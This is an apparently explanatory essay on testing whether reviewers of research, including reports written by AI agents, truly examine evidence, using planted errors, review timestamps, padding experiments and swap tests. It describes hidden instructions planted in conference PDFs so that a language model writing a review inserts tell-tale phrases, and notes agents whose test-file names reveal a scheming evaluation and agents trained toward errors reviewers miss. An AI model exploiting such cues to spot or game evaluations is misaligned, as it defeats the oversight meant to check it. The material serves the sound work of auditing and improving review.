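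Planted errors say even less about reviews of AI-written research, because agents make mistakes that a human tester might never think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A tester who has read about this mistake can plant it, but not the mistakes nobody has noticed. Training agents for reviewers' approval also tends to leave behind the errors that reviewers miss.

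There is some evidence that catching planted errors predicts good reviewing. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared the number of flaws that 124 reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript with editors' ratings of their other reviews. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The correlation was moderate, at 0.53, so either measure accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. The ratings are also only editors' opinions, and an editor may be impressed by a long list of minor faults without knowing whether the reviewer missed the serious one.

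Skill at finding one kind of error doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, working from detailed instructions, caught 91% of the planted numerical errors but only 27% of the planted citation errors. Both kinds of error are objective, so either score is an even less reliable guide to whether the same system would notice an unsupported interpretation.

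How carefully reviewers check a paper also depends on what it concludes. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assessed a paper that reported either a positive finding or no difference, but was otherwise the same. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. A tester who plants errors in disappointing reports could therefore overestimate how well the same reviewers check good news, such as a report that a training method makes scheming unlikely.

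### When a missed error does expose a reviewer

Obvious planted errors are still useful for catching nominal reviewers. Suppose a report concludes that a model became less honest because its honesty score fell from 82 to 74. A tester could swap the two numbers throughout the report but not change the conclusion. The report would look as polished as before, but anyone who read it could see that the rising score contradicts the conclusion, even without a theory of honesty.

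Suppose 20% of reviewers are nominal and would approve the altered report anyway, while engaged reviewers catch the error 90% of the time. After a reviewer misses it, the probability that the reviewer is nominal is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

A second miss, on a separate report, raises the probability to about 96%. If the error is subtler and engaged reviewers catch it only 30% of the time, which is close to the rate in the *BMJ* trial, a single miss raises the probability only from 20% to 26%. Someone who wants to expose nominal review should therefore plant errors that are very easy to see.

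Catching the exchanged numbers shows that the reviewer compared the scores with the conclusion on that occasion, but not that the reviewer would have asked whether the grading program misread a new answer format. Reviewers who know that the organisation plants errors may also start looking for reversed numbers and neglect everything else. They may resent the practice as well; Martyn mentions angry letters from reviewers who felt tricked. Swap tests don't require an agreed flaw, because they measure only whether the verdict changes when the conclusion or explanation does.

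### Two substitute answer keys

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of known answers for hard-to-supervise tasks, mainly for research on AI agents and how to supervise them. An organisation could also use both sources to test reviewers.

One way to test a reviewer is to use research that has already finished. The tester gives the reviewer a report as it stood before the outcome was known, asks for a verdict, and compares the verdict with the outcome. With 40 such reports, half of them sound, reviewer A would approve about 19 of the sound ones and 6 of the unsound ones, while reviewer B would approve about 16 of each. This test covers both rejected and approved work, whereas an escape rate covers only approved work. The mistakes in the reports are also real rather than planted.

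The reviewer must not know how the research turned out, though. For an AI reviewer, the tester can use research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Little such research exists for recent models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs for some of their proposed experiments, but an organisation that used them would be testing a different reviewer from the one it normally uses. Human specialists may well have heard how a project in their own field ended, so unpublished internal projects would be better for testing them.

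Finished research also raises the sampling problem again, because it includes only questions that somebody managed to answer. Its outcomes show whether a conclusion was true, but the reviewer had to judge whether the case for it was sound. Scored on outcomes, a referee in 1870 would be marked wrong for approving a careful paper that assumed the aether existed, and right for rejecting it because he disliked the author. To score soundness, the tester would have to work out what the evidence supported at the time, and experts may disagree about that.

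The other source is tasks that experts can settle but the tested reviewers cannot. For example, interpretability specialists could grade a set of reports on features, and engineers from another field could then review the same reports. The organisation could test whether more time, access to the raw data or help from an AI system brings the engineers' verdicts closer to the specialists'.

Writing the answer key would take several specialists. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently searched 100 trial reports for discrepancies, and a finding counted only if they and a senior colleague all agreed that the report offered no viable explanation for it. Of the 479 discrepancies that counted, 62% were spotted by only one of the three, and each scientist found about 46% of the total on average. If any one of them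 had written the key alone, a reviewer would have been marked wrong for noticing many of the discrepancies that scientist had missed, even though all four accepted them once they were pointed out.

The specialists' answer key is least useful for testing other specialists, who are the most likely to review the hardest conclusions. If specialists all tend to mistake a feature that responds to stories about con artists for one that detects deception, their key will contain the same mistake. An engineer who reviewed the report and objected to that interpretation would be marked wrong.

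## Signs that the reviewer paid attention

An auditor who doesn't know whether a conclusion is right can still examine how the reviewer worked. Document systems record when the reviewer opened a report, how long they kept it open and what they wrote in the margin. These records are easy to collect.

A trace is informative to the extent that engaged reviewers leave it more often than nominal ones. The auditor wants to know the ratio

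P(trace | engaged) / P(trace | nominal)

If 90% of careful reviewers and 90% of nominal reviewers leave at least one comment, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a comment is no evidence either way. Most signs of effort are weak evidence for the same reason, since someone who has read nothing can still type "nice work" or leave the document open. Evidence that a reviewer did *not* read something can be much stronger, because nobody can read fifty pages in twenty seconds. But a reviewer who spent only twenty seconds may still have done a real review by checking the one table that mattered.

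### How long judges spend on search warrants

The most detailed study of review times comes from the courts. An American police officer who wants to search a home usually needs a judge's approval first. The officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows "probable cause", roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Utah's officers and judges do this online, and the system records to the second when a judge opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these timestamps to time 33,465 decisions between March 2017 and January 2020.

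The median decision took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and over a tenth took a minute or less. Approvals took a median of 2:50 and denials 6:54. Judges approved 93% of applications at first submission, excluding those that officers withdrew, and 98% eventually.

The researchers were in much the same position as an auditor of research reviewers. They had no standard for which approvals were right, and they did not know how long a proper review should take. They could read only the approved affidavits, because the state had not kept the others. They could conclude little from the approval rate alone, since good applications and careless judges both raise it.

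The short times have several innocent explanations. The median approved affidavit was 979 words, which an average adult reads in about four minutes, but much of that text is routine. The researchers subtracted 188 words of boilerplate from every affidavit, and separately used a language model to pick out the passages that state the facts. Those passages had a median of 465 words, which a judge could read in under two minutes.

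Judges might also need less time for an application they had already sent back once, for a standard request to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, or for an affidavit almost identical to another. The researchers removed each of these groups in turn:

| Approvals included | Median time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |
| Without drink-driving cases | 3:11 |
| Without affidavits at least 90% similar to another | 2:38 |

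None of these explanations accounts for much of the speed. If judges were saving time on familiar text, removing the near-duplicates should have raised the median time, but the median fell.

The researchers then compared the length of each approved affidavit with the time the judge spent on it. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that length accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in time. The correlation was 0.066 when they counted only the factual passages, a change that could have affected the result, unlike subtracting 188 words from every affidavit.

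This is harder to explain away than the short times. Suppose a judge reads *v* words per minute and spends *c* minutes on clicking and thinking. An affidavit of *L* words then takes

time = *c* + *L*/*v*

Experience raises *v*, but a fast reader still needs longer for 2,000 words than for 500. Review time stops depending on length only if the judge reads about the same amount of every affidavit, possibly none of it. The comparison also doesn't require knowing how long a review ought to take, which the researchers didn't know.

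The correlation of 0.069 between affidavit length and approval time probably makes the judges look less attentive than they were. The clock kept running if a judge opened an affidavit and went to dinner, and the longest approval in the data lasted 43 hours. A few times like that can greatly lower an ordinary correlation. Suppose that each word takes a tenth of a second to read, that lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 words, and that interruptions add a standard deviation of 24 minutes. The correlation would be about 0.07 even if every judge read every word.

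The study offers some support for this doubt. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, each additional word was associated with a statistically significant increase in review time of about a tenth of a second. Median review times by type of crime also rise with length, from 1:58 for motor vehicle cases (659 words) to 3:49 for vice cases (1,416 words). De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that the weak correlation suggests "a perfunctory reading". That may still be right, because a tenth of a second per word is 600 words a minute, about the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

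The fastest approvals are more damning. Judges approved 1,863 applications within a minute, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits in these applications were about as long as the rest, with a median of 1,008 words, so short affidavits don't explain the speed. The researchers read 40 of them. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a request of nearly 2,700 words to enter at night without knocking. Reading all of it in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, some fifteen times the average adult's. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that named no owner and no place, so as written it covered any rose gold iPhone.

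The same data count against calling the whole system a rubber stamp. Judges refused 6% of first submissions and spent more than twice as long on refusals as on approvals. This is surprising, because a judge can refuse over a single missing element but needs all of them to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this to mean that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Some of the extra time may also go on typing the reason that the system requires for a refusal. Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. The researchers conclude that the average judge isn't simply rubber-stamping, but that those who approve everything may be treating review as a formality.

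### Hidden instructions at a conference

Timestamps can't show who did the reading, because a reviewer may keep a paper open for an hour while a language model writes the review. In 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to catch some of the reviewers who did this.

The conference had two rules for reviewers' use of language models. The stricter one banned it. The other allowed reviewers to use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The stricter rule applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either was fine.

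The check used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The organisers put an instruction in each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person would not normally see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the phrases were drawn at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. If both appeared in the review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to a model and pasted in its output.

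The random draw protects honest reviewers. An ordinary AI-text detector relies on how people usually write, so it can repeatedly flag an honest person whose style resembles a model's. With a random draw, style doesn't matter, because the reviewer's words cannot influence which phrases the organisers drew. If an honest review contains six phrases from the dictionary, they form 15 of its roughly 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that the organisers drew one of those 15 is about one in a billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, roughly the number at the conference, the chance of any false flag would be below 0.0001. The organisers calculated a chance of 0.0001 for the reviews under the strict rule. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was quoting it.

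They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected those 497 papers.

Not being flagged is only weak evidence that a reviewer followed the rules. Agarwal and colleagues call the check easy to circumvent, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the phrases or rewrite the text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously, and 22.5% of those under the strict rule admitted using a language model. This suggests that many violations went undetected, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the 1%, which is a share of all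 reviews, including those by people allowed some use. The survey figure also covers any use, whereas the hidden phrases mostly catch copying and pasting.

A flag also doesn't prove that a review was nominal. The organisers wrote that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Someone could have read a paper closely, reached a verdict and then asked a model to write it up. That would break the rule, but the verdict would still depend on the evidence. The check shows that the reviewer used a model and broke a promise about it, and it is far stronger evidence of this than a short review time is of inattention.

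The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes objections to the hidden instructions that NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used later in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing eight papers, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust on which reviewing depends. The test also briefly changed his verdict on a paper, even though he was paying attention. He found the instructions by accident when he converted a PDF into a Word document, assumed that the paper's authors had planted them to manipulate AI reviewers, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after finding similar text in a second paper.

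Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said that the method might remove some bad reviews but would not solve the larger problems of peer review. She also said that people blame reviewers too much because they are the visible point of failure. She had seen the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. If the phrases were the same too, the statistical protection would be much weaker than at ICML, especially since one of the reported phrases was "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted.

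Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews. Both sides may be right, because the method catches a particular kind of carelessness well, but a workplace where a few reviewers know each other well might lose more in trust than it gained from using it.

### Longer reviews look better

An organisation that can't tell from its logs who paid attention might ask experienced people to rate the reviews. Kim and colleagues collected such ratings from the area chairs who supervised ICML's reviewers. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer and were rated 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Length explained part of the difference in ratings. The rule had almost no effect on the papers' scores or on which papers the conference accepted.

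Longer reviews could deserve higher ratings because they contain more. To separate length from content, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and made a padded version of each. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned the headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the reviewer's checkbox answers, and copied in the submission's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding new criticism.

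The researchers then recruited 458 people who had reviewed or supervised reviews at the conference, and gave each of them the paper and either the original or the padded version of one review, chosen at random. The originals averaged 3.73 on a 7-point scale, and the padded versions averaged 4.29. In random pairings of a long and a short version of the same review, the long one scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If length had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

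Padding also raised every specific rating, on scales from −2 to 2. The largest increase was 0.83, for coverage, or whether the review dealt with everything it should. Ratings rose by 0.31 for how well the reviewer had supported their points and by 0.25 for how well they had understood the paper, although padding did not change the reviewer's understanding.

The raters had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment, and none of them had reviewed the paper. Somebody who knew the work well might notice that the added text was filler. But a manager who checks reviews of interpretability reports will often know the work less well than these raters did.

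Ratings from the people whose work is under review are a worse sign of attention. Goldberg and colleagues matched reviews of similar length that outsiders had rated about equally, and found that authors scored those recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than those recommending rejection. A reviewer could therefore get high ratings by approving everything.

### Which traces are hard to fake

A trace of a review is good evidence that the reviewer paid attention if it is hard to produce without reading the work. Hours logged, words written, boxes ticked and comments left all fail this test. The number of rejections also fails, because a reviewer who knows the organisation tracks it can reject every tenth report at random.

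These measures become less informative once reviewers know about them. Suppose that 90% of engaged reviewers and 20% of nominal ones keep a report open for more than ten minutes. Keeping it open that long then favours engagement by 4.5 to 1. If the organisation announces a ten-minute minimum and the shares rise to 98% and 90%, that ratio falls to less than 1.1 to 1. Falling short of the minimum also becomes weaker evidence of nominal review, at 5 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

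Wait times like these also push honest reviewers into pointless waiting.

Three patterns are more useful.

**Time that varies with difficulty.** Forty review times can show whether a reviewer slows down where the work is harder, which a single time can't. It is better to use difficulty that a reviewer can discover only by reading than to use length, because anyone can see the page count and wait accordingly. For example, two ten-page reports might both conclude that a model became less honest. In one, the score fell on every type of question. In the other, it fell on one type and rose on the rest, which the reader discovers on page seven. An engaged reviewer should usually take longer over the second. To rank the reports by difficulty, the organisation can time a few independent readers, who need not agree on whether the conclusions are right. It should also stop the clock when the reviewer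 is inactive, and compare ranks or medians, so that one long break doesn't hide the pattern, as may have happened in Utah.

One sign is that the comments fit only the report under review. An example is "The passages on page 4 are all about con artists, so does the feature respond to a model's own lies?", whereas "Consider adding more controls" suits almost any report. An auditor can test for this by taking a reviewer's comments on ten reports, discarding anything the reviewer could have taken from the summaries, removing titles and page numbers, and asking a colleague to match the shuffled comments to the reports. Somebody guessing would get one right on average, so if the colleague gets eight right, the comments depend on the reports. Language models have weakened this test because they can produce a page of specific comments in seconds. Such comments show that someone or something processed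 the report, but not that the reviewer did.

One sign of attention is that the reviewer's questions changed the substance of the report. Suppose the question about con artists leads the agent to run another test, and the report's conclusion changes from "detects deception" to "responds to stories about deception". The auditor can see this change by comparing versions, and it is difficult to cause by accident. It is weaker evidence of attention when the author is an AI agent that will carry out any request, because a reviewer could ask for a random additional test each time. The auditor should therefore count changes to the claim, the evidence or the stated confidence, and ignore changes of wording. A lack of changes proves little over a few reports, because good work may not need any.

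An auditor learns more from looking for these signs across many reviews than in a single review. If a reviewer spends four minutes on every report, writes comments that could apply to any of them and has never changed a conclusion, the reviews are probably nominal, even though each of those facts has an innocent explanation.

### The objection that experts are fast

Experienced reviewers are often quick because they know where to look, like the interpretability researcher who needs only ten seconds with a feature's top passages. A rule that penalises short reviews would penalise her for her skill. Many of the judges and lawyers who saw the Utah results made a similar point.

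A single fast review may reflect expertise, which is a good reason not to set minimum times. Expertise is less convincing as an explanation for a whole pattern of review times. It should speed up all reviews, but hard ones should still take longer than easy ones. Judges in one district receive similar applications over time, so if they all worked close to the best speed for the job, their times should be similar. In the most extreme case, the slowest judge in a district took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

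Each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval, which could reflect greater skill or habit. Judges with a law degree took more than five minutes longer than those without one and were less likely to approve, which counts somewhat against expertise as the explanation for the speed. But only about 7% of the judges lacked a law degree, and the difference in time was of borderline statistical significance.

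An expert might also read only until the case is clear. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not rule this out, but they reply that later facts in an affidavit can undermine earlier ones. The same is true of research reports. The first page may describe a large drop in an honesty score, while an appendix mentions that the grading program failed on a third of the answers. An expert who stopped after the first page would have reviewed that page quickly and competently, but her review of the appendix would be nominal.

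### Why attention is not enough

A verdict can depend on the evidence only if information from the evidence reaches whoever decides. This usually requires the reviewer to look at the evidence, so attention is usually necessary. But a reviewer may already know the data from watching the experiment, or may rely on a colleague who read the logs and would have objected to a problem. In both cases the reviewer's own record could be almost empty even though the verdict depended on the evidence.

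Attention is never sufficient, because a reviewer can read every page and still approve the conclusions regardless of the evidence. The reviewer might have promised the team a signature by Friday, or might believe that refusing is pointless, and the logs would still show a thorough reading. Reviewers who do let the evidence decide can still miss what is wrong with it, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers often did after nearly two hours on a paper.

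## Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

An investigator can test whether reading a report affected the verdict by changing the evidence and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### The swap test

Take the report that concludes a model became less honest because its honesty score fell from 82 to 74. Suppose it also includes a control test, which asks the same factual questions but gives the model no reason to lie, and the control score stayed at 91. The model apparently still knows the answers, so the conclusion is reasonable. The investigator prepares two altered versions:

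- The first keeps the conclusion and changes the result. The control score now falls from 91 to 83, both in the table and wherever the text mentions it. The model may simply have forgotten some facts, so the conclusion no longer follows.
- The second keeps the result and changes the conclusion. The control score is steady at 91, but the report concludes that training damaged the model's memory and did not affect its honesty.

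All three versions have the same layout, length and author. Each reviewer gets one of them at random, mixed in with ordinary work. The test works even if nobody knows whether the model really became less honest. If reviewers approve all three versions equally often, the control scores aren't influencing their verdicts.

With enough reports, the investigator can put a number on content sensitivity:

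difference = share of matched reports approved − share of swapped reports approved

No reviewer should see two versions of the same report, since the comparison would give the test away.

### How many reports the test needs

Suppose a reviewer approves 55 of 60 matched reports and 51 of 60 swapped ones. The approval rates are 92% and 85%, so the difference is about 7 points. An approximate 95% interval is

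difference ± 1.96 × √[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]

where *m* and *s* are the two approval rates and *n* is the number of reports of each kind. This comes to 6.7 ± 11.4, or roughly −5 to 18 points. The reviewer might be ignoring the evidence or using it a little. But the result does rule out anything like the 65 points that separated reviewer A's approval rates for sound and unsound work.

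A second reviewer approves 55 matched reports and 12 swapped ones. The approval rates differ by 72 percentage points, with an interval of about 59 to 84, so these verdicts clearly depend on the evidence. They could still be poor verdicts, because a reviewer who checked only the control score might show just as large a difference.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, the investigator needs roughly

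*n* = 7.85 × [*m*(1 − *m*) + *s*(1 − *s*)] / *d*²

reports of each kind. For a difference of 7 points, with the first reviewer's approval rates, that means about 360. For 20 points (90% against 70%), it means about 60. The formula gives only four for the second reviewer, which is too few for the approximation to work, but ten of each would usually be enough.

Showing that a reviewer uses the evidence is therefore much easier than showing that a reviewer ignores it. No number of reports can prove that the difference is exactly zero. Even narrowing the first reviewer's interval to plus or minus five points would take about 310 reports of each kind.

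Few people will review 620 test reports, so an organisation would probably have to pool results from several reviewers. But a pooled difference of 7 points could mean that every reviewer uses the evidence slightly, or that one in ten is as responsive as the second reviewer and the rest ignore the evidence. The interval should also be wider than the formula gives, because verdicts from the same person tend to resemble each other.

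### Reviewers who like the result

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) invited 75 guest reviewers from a behaviourist journal to assess a short paper about an invented experiment. The experiment tested whether children who receive prizes for solving puzzles lose interest once the prizes stop. Behaviourists mostly denied this, and Mahoney assumed that his reviewers did too. One group saw results that supported their view, and another saw results that contradicted it. The two versions had the same introduction, methods and graph, except that the labels on two of the curves were swapped.

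Mahoney got 67 reviews across five groups. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 6 (accept), the average recommendation was 3.2 for the welcome results and 1.8 for the unwelcome ones. Reviewers also rated the methods at 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome, though the methods were identical. The paper accidentally described dividing eight children into groups of three, while its results table showed twelve children. Of the reviewers who saw unwelcome results, 71% pointed out this mistake, compared with 25% of those who saw welcome ones.

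The groups were small, and reviewers often disagreed about the same version. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, therefore warns that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance in who was assigned to each. He also notes that the reviewers probably didn't all hold the view Mahoney attributed to them.

In Emerson and colleagues' larger orthopaedics trial, which EASE summarises, reviewers recommended publication 97.3% of the time when the paper reported a positive finding and 80.0% of the time when it reported no difference. The methods section was identical in both versions, but reviewers scored it 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other. They also found fewer planted errors in the positive version, an average of 0.41 compared with 0.85.

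The preference may be weaker elsewhere. *Metascience on Peer Review* describes a later field experiment that also varied statistical significance, and Discover magazine reports that earlier similar experiments generally found larger effects. For real submissions, *Publication bias in editorial decision making* estimates that the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results, after adjusting for study quality, but the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.96. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found that reviewers' recommendations did favour significant results.

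Some preference of this kind is defensible, because a positive trial may be more useful and a result that contradicts everything a reviewer knows is some evidence that the experiment went wrong. Neither reason excuses missing the eight children.

These findings show that verdicts can depend on the result, but not that they depend on whether the result supports the conclusion. In both of Emerson's versions, the conclusion agreed with the data, so a reviewer could have judged either one by whether they liked its conclusion, without looking at a table.

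Suppose reviewers of the honesty report behave like this. They approve 97% of reports that blame dishonesty and 80% of reports that blame forgetting, whatever the control test found:

| | Report concludes "less honest" | Report concludes "forgot facts" |
|---|---|---|
| Control score steady | 97% (matched) | 80% (swapped) |
| Control score fell | 97% (swapped) | 80% (matched) |

An investigator who used only the top row would find a difference of 17 points and might conclude that these reviewers read the evidence. Across all four cells, the matched and swapped reports both average 88.5%, so the difference is zero. The left-hand column alone would give the right answer here, but it would fail with reviewers who favour a steady control score regardless of the conclusion. A swap test therefore needs to pair both results with both conclusions.

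### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Two of Mahoney's other groups of reviewers came closer to this. They saw ambiguous data, in which one group of children had higher but declining scores. Thirteen reviewers read a discussion arguing that prizes had not undermined the children's interest, and 14 read one arguing that they had. The average recommendations were 0.5 and 1.4, respectively. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real one.

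Reversing a conclusion reveals nominal review only when reviewers approve both versions. These reviewers mostly rejected both, and one complained that the conclusions were "completely unsupported by their own findings". A careful reader should respond that way to data that support neither conclusion.

If reviewers approve opposite conclusions about the same data, the investigator can calculate a minimum error rate without knowing which conclusion, if either, is right. Suppose reviewers approve "the data show that the model became less honest" 90% of the time and "the data show that it did not" 80% of the time. The same data can't show both, so at least one conclusion is unsound, and reviewers approved it at least 80% of the time.

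When conclusions are cautious, both readings may be defensible. If the honesty report had no control test, "the drop may reflect dishonesty" and "the drop may reflect forgetting" would both be fair, and a reviewer could reasonably approve either. The investigator can reduce this problem by making each version claim more, or by adding a result that favours one reading. But then somebody has to judge which reading the evidence favours. That is easier than judging which reading is true, but specialists may still disagree in the hardest cases. In those cases, a small difference between matched and swapped approvals would not show that the review was nominal.

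*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, related test of cancer specialists, which changed the wording of trial summaries more than their conclusions. The original summaries covered 30 trials with no significant benefit on their main outcomes, and made the treatments sound better than the evidence justified. The researchers wrote a neutral version of each, in one case changing "at least as effective" as the comparator to "not more effective". Clinicians and cancer researchers rated the treatments' benefit 0.71 points higher on a 0–10 scale when they read the favourable wording. Some of that difference may be a fair response to evidence, because at least one of the rewritten summaries also reported different secondary results.

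Yun and colleagues gave the same pairs to 22 language models, and the favourable wording shifted every model's ratings more than it had shifted the experts'. This was true even of models that were good at recognising such wording when asked about it directly, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified it with 97% accuracy. A reviewer who can spot an inflated conclusion may therefore still not take the inflation into account when giving a verdict.

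### Explanations that belong to another case

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) swapped explanations rather than conclusions. Their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people without technical training. Researchers can make the same swap with descriptions of a neural network's features.

A forecasting program predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. For each week, a judge saw the forecast, the data behind it, how much each input had contributed, and the program's usual accuracy. The judge then chose which of four ranges it thought the forecast's error fell in, and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Some judges also saw a written explanation of that forecast, and others saw an explanation of a different week's forecast.

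| Explanation | Judgements | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For another week | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Confidence rose with real explanations (*p* = 0.002) and with wrong ones, though the second rise was borderline significant (*p* = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence.

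That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish that real and wrong explanations are equivalent. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality when the estimate is imprecise. The researchers decided in advance how small a difference in accuracy would count as no effect, and wanted at least a 95% probability that the true difference was that small, but the probability they found was 43%.

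The explanations made so little difference to accuracy partly because every judge already had the figures that the text paraphrased and could ignore it without losing information. The rise in confidence is harder to excuse, because the mismatch should often have been easy to see. The sample explanation that Lukassen and colleagues print begins by stating the forecast, which a judge could have compared with the forecast in front of it. But nobody asked the judges whether the explanation fitted or whether they would approve it, so the experiment bears only indirectly on review.

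People seem to like empty explanations too. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers solve chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. Some workers got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Others got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or none at all. Shymanski and colleagues report that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality. Satisfaction is different from approval, but a reviewer who is satisfied with a report's explanation may stop checking.

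### Swaps that give themselves away

A reviewer can sometimes catch a swapped conclusion without following the argument, for example when it mentions a different model or benchmark from the rest of the report. Approving a swapped report is therefore stronger evidence of nominal review than rejecting one is of careful review.

Investigators can make the swaps harder to spot by taking the replacement result from a very similar experiment and updating every sentence that mentions the result. They can then show a colleague only the introduction and conclusion of each report and ask which reports were altered. If the colleague does better than chance, the wording reveals the swaps.

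Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tried to solve this problem for AI reviewers. They used a language model to make small edits to 133 published AI papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions. One edit turned a claim to beat certain earlier systems into a claim to beat "all existing models". Another lowered a score from 0.907 to 0.807. Because an AI reviewer's output can change after any edit, they also made control versions with harmless changes to spelling, grammar or layout. Reviews of the damaged papers should therefore be compared with reviews of these controls, not with reviews of the originals.

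None of the twelve AI reviewing set-ups responded significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless edits. To check that the test could detect a response, Dycke and Gurevych also constructed artificial reviews that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and the test did find a significant difference for these. Human readers judged that about 90% of the edits meant to break the logic harmed the paper's soundness. But readers who checked the same edits agreed only slightly better than chance, which shows how hard it is to make an edit both subtle and indisputable.

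Newer systems do somewhat better on these papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that the best of seven AI reviewers mentioned the altered finding, result or conclusion in 27% of 115 papers.

Using papers that already contain a mismatch avoids the problem of artificial edits. For *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 31 manuscripts in which a human reviewer had found a figure or table that contradicted the text. Six AI models wrote 1,445 reviews of them. Of these reviews, 61% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% met the researchers' standard for identifying the contradiction, and a human check suggested that this standard was lenient. In the 25 manuscripts where the flawed item could be compared with a sound one nearby, reviews mentioned the flawed one 58% of the time and the sound one 54% of the time. The interval for that difference,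 −5.5 to 14 points, is similar to the first reviewer's.

### Secrecy and warning

A swap test works best if reviewers don't know about it, but some may resent the deception when they find out. Mahoney told his reviewers afterwards, and 57 of them answered a questionnaire. Most were surprised, curious and broadly approving, but 13 reacted badly, mainly to the deception. Some had put in a lot of work, including one who had calculated a statistical analysis by hand on the invented data and another who had written almost 2,000 words. Annoying a quarter of the reviewers once is tolerable for a journal that uses guest reviewers, but probably not for a team of eight who work together every day.

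One solution is to get reviewers' consent without revealing the details of the test. According to Boudreau, the emergency medicine journal that tested its reviewers with an invented migraine trial wrote to them two months earlier to say that it would soon evaluate their performance and that they could opt out. It did not tell them what the test was or when it would happen. An organisation that reviews safety research also needs to keep a list of altered reports and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, so that nobody relies on a false result.

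But reviewers who know about a test may behave differently. The *BMJ* trial by Godlee, Gale and Martyn provides a little evidence on this, because it included a group of reviewers who didn't know they were in a study. Boudreau reports that they found about as many of the planted errors as the informed reviewers did. He also uses the trial to show how hard it is to prove that something has no effect, since each group contained only a few dozen reviewers. And the informed reviewers knew only that the journal was studying ways to improve peer review. A warning that some conclusions don't match their results would tell reviewers much more about what to look for.

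A warned reviewer's score is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much that reviewer normally uses the evidence. Rejecting swapped reports after a warning shows only that the reviewer can compare conclusions with results when there is a reason to, but approving them is especially strong evidence that the review is nominal. Permanent tests always give reviewers that reason, which is an improvement as long as they don't neglect the rest of the review.

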